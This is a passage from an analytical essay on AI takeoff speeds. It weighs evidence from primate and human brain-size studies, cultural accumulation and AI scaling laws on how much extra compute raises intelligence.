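A chimpanzee's brain is about 230 times the size of a mouse lemur's, yet the two species differed reliably on only two of the six groups of tasks. In the memory task, mouse lemurs found hidden food 67% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The seven species did not differ reliably on the social tasks combined.

Fichtel and colleagues conclude that brain size has no clear-cut link with the abilities the battery measures, but they do not claim that lemurs are as clever as apes. Most tasks offered two or three choices, so an animal that guessed still got food half or a third of the time. Fish and insects have some of the same basic skills. Monkeys and lemurs may have beaten apes at reading a person's intentions by going to the cup the person's hand kept approaching. The samples were also small, and a test with five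 baboons could easily miss a real difference.

The battery detected some differences, especially in keeping track of objects in space, where apes and baboons beat the lemurs. But if it barely distinguishes a mouse lemur from a chimpanzee on most of its scales, a tie between chimpanzees and young children is weak evidence that they have equal individual ability. The children's advantage in social learning is better evidence because the test did detect it, though it comes from one task with a human teacher.

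The cultural intelligence hypothesis also partly depends on brain differences, because absorbing a culture is an ability of an individual brain. Chimpanzees raised among people hear plenty of language but do not learn science from it. The hypothesis is about which abilities changed, and leaves open whether extra neurons or better algorithms changed them.

### What natural selection was selecting for

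The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time, but disputes what this implies for AI. He argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was not selecting for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, because these hardly affect a chimpanzee's success in having offspring. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees' ancestors much better at these things could therefore have gone unmade for millions of years, until circumstances changed and such changes began to help them reproduce.

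Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group and its descendants. But AI developers want useful systems at every stage. Christiano expects them to find simple, useful changes early, so a system able to transform the world would come after others that were nearly as useful. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

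Someone who studies physics for years and then turns to abstract algebra may learn it very quickly because of that earlier study. The progress would look sudden to anyone who saw only the algebra, but it would not show that algebra can only be learned all at once.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an online reply to Christiano, argues that the human case still provides weak evidence for sudden jumps. Natural selection proceeds by small steps and cannot look ahead. If small steps produced a rapid gain in intelligence, some small changes to a mind must have large effects, and AI developers could come across such changes too. The reply adds that developers don't optimise directly for intelligence either, since they rely on narrower measures. One commenter defended Christiano, suggesting that progress may have been continuous once selection for intelligence began, and fast only by the standards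 of evolution.

Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the reply in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. He thought Christiano had given reasons why AI might develop differently, but not why it would develop smoothly. He inferred from human evolution that a modest number of genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like animal can produce a huge range of skills at once. Abilities that selection favoured for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals later proved sufficient for building nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees share most of the design of our brains but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He allowed that the AI training methods of the time might follow a smoother path, because they learn vast numbers of shallow patterns from large data sets.

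This is good evidence that a general ability can have uses it was not selected for, but weaker evidence that the ability arrived suddenly. People had brains at least as large as ours tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Most of the growth in human achievement came after the growth in brains, as we would expect if accumulated knowledge caused much of it. Yudkowsky's argument requires a jump in the ability of individual minds, and a jump in what civilisations can do does not show that one occurred.

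Christiano's argument also has an unproven step, which Ngo tried to isolate. Ngo asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers can be relied on to find such changes. He gave about a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and a 30% chance that developers will keep finding and using whatever makes AI more capable.

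Ngo considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture and gave each a rough probability. He put 40% on culture being of little use until an animal's other abilities are good enough, at which point its value would naturally jump. He put 45% on culture being useful earlier but hard for selection to promote, since language doesn't help an animal that has nobody to talk to. He put the remaining 15% on cultural skills being too complex to evolve without considerable prior intelligence. Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well, and Ngo had doubts about it because other cooperative behaviour has evolved despite similar obstacles, for instance by starting among relatives.

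One commenter replied that simple changes must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky can take it as proof that simple changes have large effects, while Christiano can take it as a sign that evolution passed over something developers would have looked for.

Developers sometimes overlook useful ideas. Ngo cites the field's neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons*. Such an oversight could matter more as hardware grows, because developers could immediately apply far more computing power to an idea found late. Christiano's argument requires developers to search thoroughly for useful changes as well as pursue the right goal, but he has shown only that their goal differs from evolution's.

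### Culture as training data

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, uses machine learning terms to argue for the role of culture. Evolution slowly adjusts the genes that set up a brain, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies.

Pope assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates per second. Over a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection changes the genes once. If even a ten-thousandth of the learning passes into culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how much one update in a brain is worth against one generation of selection. But the ratio is so large that the estimate could be wrong by a large factor and still support his point.

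On this account, humans pulled ahead because culture let them keep an enormous amount of learning that animals had been losing. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to recover, because developers already put most of their computing power into training a single large model and keep the result. The model also learns from text that contains much of human culture. Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen, for example if AIs took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but he doesn't think the human case is evidence for it.

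Pope's argument works well against a simple analogy between evolution and AI training. But models may also learn things while people are using them, and developers may not keep what they learn. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) argues against a sudden takeoff, though in the comments he noted that the language models of the time were much less efficient at accumulating their own experience than at learning from existing human knowledge. That resembles the position of animals before culture. Pope's conclusion requires the amount of discarded learning to be small, which he has not shown.

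Cannell regards human intelligence as a one-time transition. He thinks our brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a critique of his views on the brain's efficiency, he estimated that a human brain gets perhaps ten times the training computation of a chimpanzee's. He attributed a factor of three to size, a factor of two to a longer childhood and the rest to a slightly better design.

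Cannell thinks the change in data mattered far more. A chimpanzee learns from its own life, which he put at about 10⁸ seconds of experience. That is only three years, which looks too low for an animal that lives for decades. A human gets about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, and much of that is language, which condenses what other people have learned. The data available to each person therefore grows with the population.

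Suppose the useful data per person grows as the square root of the population. If the population grew a hundredfold, each person would then have ten times as much to learn from, with no change in anyone's brain. The same population growth would give each chimpanzee almost nothing more to learn from. Cannell says that even if data per person grew much more slowly than the population, it would make a radical difference, and that a species goes through this change only once.

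Another commenter asked why a larger mind shouldn't gain a lead over humans like the one humans have over chimpanzees. One human would easily outdo any number of chimpanzees at science, even if the chimpanzees worked together at enormous speed. By the same reasoning, a mind like a human brain scaled up three times might outdo many fast minds of ordinary human size. The commenter suggested that a larger brain could hold a more complicated idea all at once, while a person has to examine it piece by piece and may miss connections.

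Cannell agreed that a larger brain would gain new abilities, but he expected them to be more like new skills and knowledge than another change on the scale of language. He did not think that limits on working memory hold people back much. He also said that further transitions might be possible, but that bigger brains would not automatically produce them. That is a reasonable default, but Cannell has not shown that the new skills would be modest. A commenter on his post objected that his arguments against AI leaving humans behind might equally have ruled out humans leaving other animals behind.

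The chimpanzee comparison is also weaker than it looks. The human in it has language and an education, and someone who had grown up with neither would not do any science. So the comparison shows that a human brain together with human culture beats any number of chimpanzees, but not how much of the advantage comes from brain size. Separating the effects of brain size and culture would require comparing minds of different sizes that had all learned from the same culture.

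## What differences among people and AI scaling laws suggest about the size of the return

Living people differ in brain size, but their brains share almost the same design, and people in one country grow up with much the same language, schools and stock of knowledge. So we should learn more about the effect of hardware from the relation between brain size and ability among people than from comparing species.

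### Brain volume and IQ

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 brain-scan studies of more than 26,000 people. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. On average, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 0.24 standard deviations higher, or 3.6 IQ points. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ.

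Earlier estimates were higher. The first scanner study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, and the 2005 analysis behind Yudkowsky's figure of 0.3 found 0.33. Early studies of an effect often exaggerate it, and researchers are more likely to publish strong results. The estimate also depends on which studies analysts include and whether they correct for samples whose members are unusually alike. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis under many combinations of these choices. Most reasonable combinations gave values in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

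As Yudkowsky warned, childhood nutrition or disease could produce such a correlation. Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, tried to avoid this problem with Mendelian randomization. Children inherit gene variants from their parents by chance, so variants that slightly enlarge the brain should be mostly unrelated to diet or schooling. Researchers divide the amount such a variant adds to ability by the amount it adds to brain size. If a variant adds 0.011 SD to ability and 0.05 SD to size, the estimated effect of size on ability is 0.011/0.05, or 0.22.

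Korologou-Linden and colleagues found the same value, with one SD more intracranial volume raising cognitive ability by 0.22 SD (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.33). But their method works only if the genetic variants affect ability solely through brain size, and there is a sign that they don't. When the researchers ran the analysis in reverse, one SD more ability appeared to enlarge children's intracranial volume by 0.40 SD. It is hard to see how higher ability could enlarge the skull that much. More likely, many of the same genes make a brain both larger and better in other respects. In some of the samples, the variants chosen for their link with ability explained more of the variation in brain volume than in ability, and the reverse effect weakened once the researchers removed the variants for which this was most pronounced. If shared genes are the explanation, 0.22 is probably too high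 as well.

Brain volume is also not quite the same as hardware. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that apparently nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, perhaps because counting neurons requires dissolving the brain.

### From a correlation to a return on hardware

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the correlation between brain size and IQ to estimate the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power. One SD of human brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold increase is ln 10 / ln 1.12, or about 20 SD. At 0.3 SD of IQ per SD of brain size, it would add about 6 SD, or 90 IQ points.

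Greenblatt thinks this is probably too high for AI. Developers who train a larger model usually give it more data too, so ten times the training compute allows a model only about three times as large. That halves the estimate to 3 SD. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron, in which case a 12% larger brain has more than 12% extra hardware. If the number of connections grows as the square of brain size, the estimate is again 3 SD. For growth halfway between linear and quadratic he gives 5 SD, although his own figures work out at about 4. Part of the correlation may come from ageing, which shrinks brains and lowers scores, or from harmful mutations that do both. One difference would raise the estimate for AI: a larger model would get more data to learn from, while people with larger brains do not. He ends up at around 4 or 5 SD, but gives this line of evidence little weight.

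Hominid brains roughly tripled in size, which is an increase of 9.7 SD by the same arithmetic. With the correlation of 0.3, tripling would add 2.9 SD of ability, or 44 IQ points. With the genetic estimate of 0.22, it would add 2.1 SD, or 32 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.2 SD. Only about one person in 500 is 2.9 SD above average, but the gap between that person and the average is far smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees.

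By the same calculation, shrinking an average human brain to a third of its size would lower IQ to between 56 and 68. Most people with scores in that range can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. So either the slope gets much steeper below the human range, or most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from something other than size. Yudkowsky believed the latter.

Neither calculation is safe, because the data cover such a narrow range of brain sizes. Almost everybody's brain is within about 40% of the average. Greenblatt's method assumes that each *percentage* increase in size adds the same amount of IQ. Within the human range, this is nearly impossible to tell apart from the assumption that each extra *millilitre* adds the same amount. But under the second assumption, a threefold brain, which is 200% larger than normal, is 200/12, or about 17 SD, above average. The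 IQ gain is then 5 SD instead of 2.9, and for a tenfold brain it is 22 SD instead of 6. The curve could just as well flatten, for instance because signals take too long to cross a very large brain.

The result also depends on how much hardware varies among people. *How wide is human level intelligence*, a question tickybob posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a standard deviation of 10 to 17% for the number of neurons in the human cortex. At 17%, tripling is only 7 SD, and the gain at a correlation of 0.3 drops to 2.1 SD.

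IQ is a poor measure this far above average. Test designers set the scale by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve. On that curve, only about one person in a billion scores at least 6 SD above average, so there are too few people to define scores much higher than that.

### Scaling laws

AI developers can build the same design at many sizes and measure each one, which nobody can do with brains. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, to predict the next piece of a text. They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually follows.

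When data were plentiful, loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model cut its loss by 5%, and tripling it cut loss by 8%. For training compute, with model size and data chosen to make the best use of it, the exponent was −0.050. *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, defines accuracy as one divided by loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

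Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models, with about five times as much data for a model eight times the size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that data should grow in proportion to the model. Their formula includes a minimum loss, since no model can predict text perfectly, and separate terms for the loss due to limited size and limited data. The size term falls as *N*^−0.34, so tripling a model's size removes about 31% of the loss that comes from its being too small. This 31% and the earlier 8% describe much the same curve, but the 8% is a share of the total loss, while the 31% is a share of only the part that a larger model could remove.

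Forecasters in 2026 still use the rule that training data and model size should grow together. But no single exponent now describes how much an AI gains from compute, because developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them reason for longer before replying. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for the trial-and-error training of o1, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 33% to 66%.

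### Similar brains and very different abilities

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge saw a conflict between these laws and ordinary experience. If returns on size are this low, people should be about equally able, since hardly anyone's brain is twice the size of anyone else's. By Kaplan's formula, a 12% larger brain would reduce loss by less than 1%. Yet a few people make most scientific advances while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

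One of Millidge's answers is that a small fall in loss may make many more tasks achievable. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a mind gets each step wrong 2% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 13% of the time. If the error rate falls by 8%, to 1.84%, the success rate rises only to 16%. But suppose that 84% of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can know which of several good words a writer will choose. An 8% fall in total loss then removes half of the avoidable part. If errors on the problem also halve, the success rate rises from 13% to 37%, and for a problem of 300 steps it rises from 0.2% to 5%.

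So low returns in loss are compatible with high returns in what a mind can do, but also with almost any other return in ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that scaling laws make testable predictions about error rates but not about which abilities appear as errors fall, or when.

Another of Millidge's answers is that people differ in ability for reasons unrelated to brain size. Each of us carries harmful mutations, which might make signals between neurons noisier. This noise would do little damage to object recognition, which takes one quick pass through the brain, but a lot to a long chain of reasoning. Some people may also have finer wiring that gets more out of each neuron, though Millidge doubted that such differences would produce a smooth bell curve of ability. Readers of his post added that the brain's learning settings probably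 vary, and that a child who enjoys mathematics will spend years practising it. One compared people to AI models trained on chips with different faults. Averaging over a species removes these individual differences, so the effect of brain size is much easier to see between species than between individuals.

Millidge also suggested that the differences are smaller than they look, because test designers leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do or that nobody can. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports in *The range of human intelligence* that people's performance differs widely at some kinds of work, but notes that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of the difference.

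Millidge favoured a mixture of unlocked tasks and mutations. The correlation of 0.24 supports giving the larger role to mutations and other differences unrelated to size, since brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. That also fits Yudkowsky's remark about von Neumann. Part of the puzzle remains, because 3.6 IQ points is still a lot to get from a 1% fall in loss. Unlocked tasks may well account for that.

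### How long a larger brain would need to learn

The physicist Claudius Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, used scaling laws to suggest why human brains did not grow further. Fully training a model takes compute proportional to the square of its size. If a normal brain takes 15 years to train, he reasoned, one twice as large needs four times as long, or 60 years. He added that AI models improve slowly for most of their training and quickly near the end, so someone with the larger brain would lag behind other people for 40 or 50 years.

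The step from compute to time is wrong. Gros defines training compute as the total of all resources, including chips and time. A brain with twice as many neurons also does about twice as much computing each year, so it would do four times the computing in 30 years. Counting training examples gives the same answer. Compute grows with the square of model size because a model twice the size does twice as much work on each example and needs twice as many examples, and only the extra examples take extra years. With Kaplan's older rule for how much data a model needs, the figure would be 25 years.

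The lag is doubtful too. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same number of examples, so a child with a brain twice as large should be ahead of other children of the same age, even if it took 30 years to get the full benefit. A longer childhood is still a disadvantage, and the hominid record fits a mild version of the idea that larger brains take longer to train. By Kaplan's rule, a brain three times as large needs about 2.3 times as much experience, and Cannell put human childhood at about twice the length of a chimpanzee's. The agreement may be a coincidence, since nobody knows whether brains follow the same rule.

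### What ten times the compute is worth in IQ points

Greenblatt prefers evidence from AI models. He measures their inputs in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as the extra computing power that would have given the same improvement. He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT, a test for college applicants, by 1.2 SD on the law school admission test, and by 1.9 SD on a calculus exam. It had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Three later OpenAI models each used roughly ten times as much effective compute in trial-and-error training as the one before, and performance in programming contests and competition mathematics rose by about 1 SD from each model to the next. He estimated a gain of slightly more than 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute,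 with very wide error bars.

A forecaster writing online in 2026 reached a much higher figure, about 50 IQ points or 3.3 SD, by comparing how test success rises with IQ in people and with effective compute in AI models. On a typical IQ question, the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. AI models typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, as effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two ranges are equivalent, ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 points. The forecaster gave a range of 25 to 100 points.

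The comparison is weak because an IQ question is a single item, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard items in proportions its designers choose. One reader objected that the curves mostly reflect how people design and release benchmarks. More direct evidence suggests a smaller return. On a set of IQ questions kept offline, so that the answers could not be in the models' training data, the best AI scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The forecaster regards this as an underestimate, because AI skills are uneven and a few weak areas hold down the total score, but the rise is close to Greenblatt's 1 SD. The forecaster later conceded that the analogy with ordinary IQ scales was unjustified.

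To compare these figures with the ones from brains, suppose a model triples in size and trains on three times as much data. That takes nine times the compute, or 95% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain from tripling size |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ | 2.9 SD (44 points) |
| Genetic estimate of 0.22 | 2.1 SD (32 points) |
| AI exam and contest results, 1 SD per tenfold compute | 1.0 SD (14 points) |
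| Widths of test questions, 50 points per tenfold compute | 3.2 SD (48 points) |

The exam and contest results are the best guide of the four for someone deciding whether to add chips to an AI, because they come from AI models and cover actual tenfold increases, rather than extrapolating from differences of 12% to ones many times larger. Greenblatt expects the returns to move closer to the brain's as AI becomes strongly superhuman. The models he compared also differed in their algorithms, so the 1 SD is a return on hardware only to the extent that effective compute correctly converts better algorithms into an equivalent amount of hardware.

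### How AI progress divides between compute and software

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter more than hardware in AI, as he thought they had in hominids. As evidence, he argued in 2013 that in most improving areas of computing, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer would outperform ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He was sure of this for chess, even though chess programmers put in far less effort than chip makers.

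Forethought's more recent *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. This split is an input to a simulation, not a measurement. The paper also counts data and the tools built around a model as software. By that definition, the language and schooling that a human brain learns from would be software too.

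An even split between compute and software is consistent with Yudkowsky's comparison. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If software supplies half of that on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of √15, or 3.9, each year. A chip that doubles in power every two years improves by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so modern algorithms on an old computer would still easily beat old algorithms on a modern one. Compute accounts for the other half of the growth because companies have been buying far more chips, which Yudkowsky's comparison of one computer with another leaves out.

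Software's contribution is also harder to separate from hardware's than a percentage suggests. In Forethought's simulation, software improves through researchers' work and through experiments that test their ideas, and the experiments need compute. Some of the progress credited to software is therefore due to the chips that ran the experiments.
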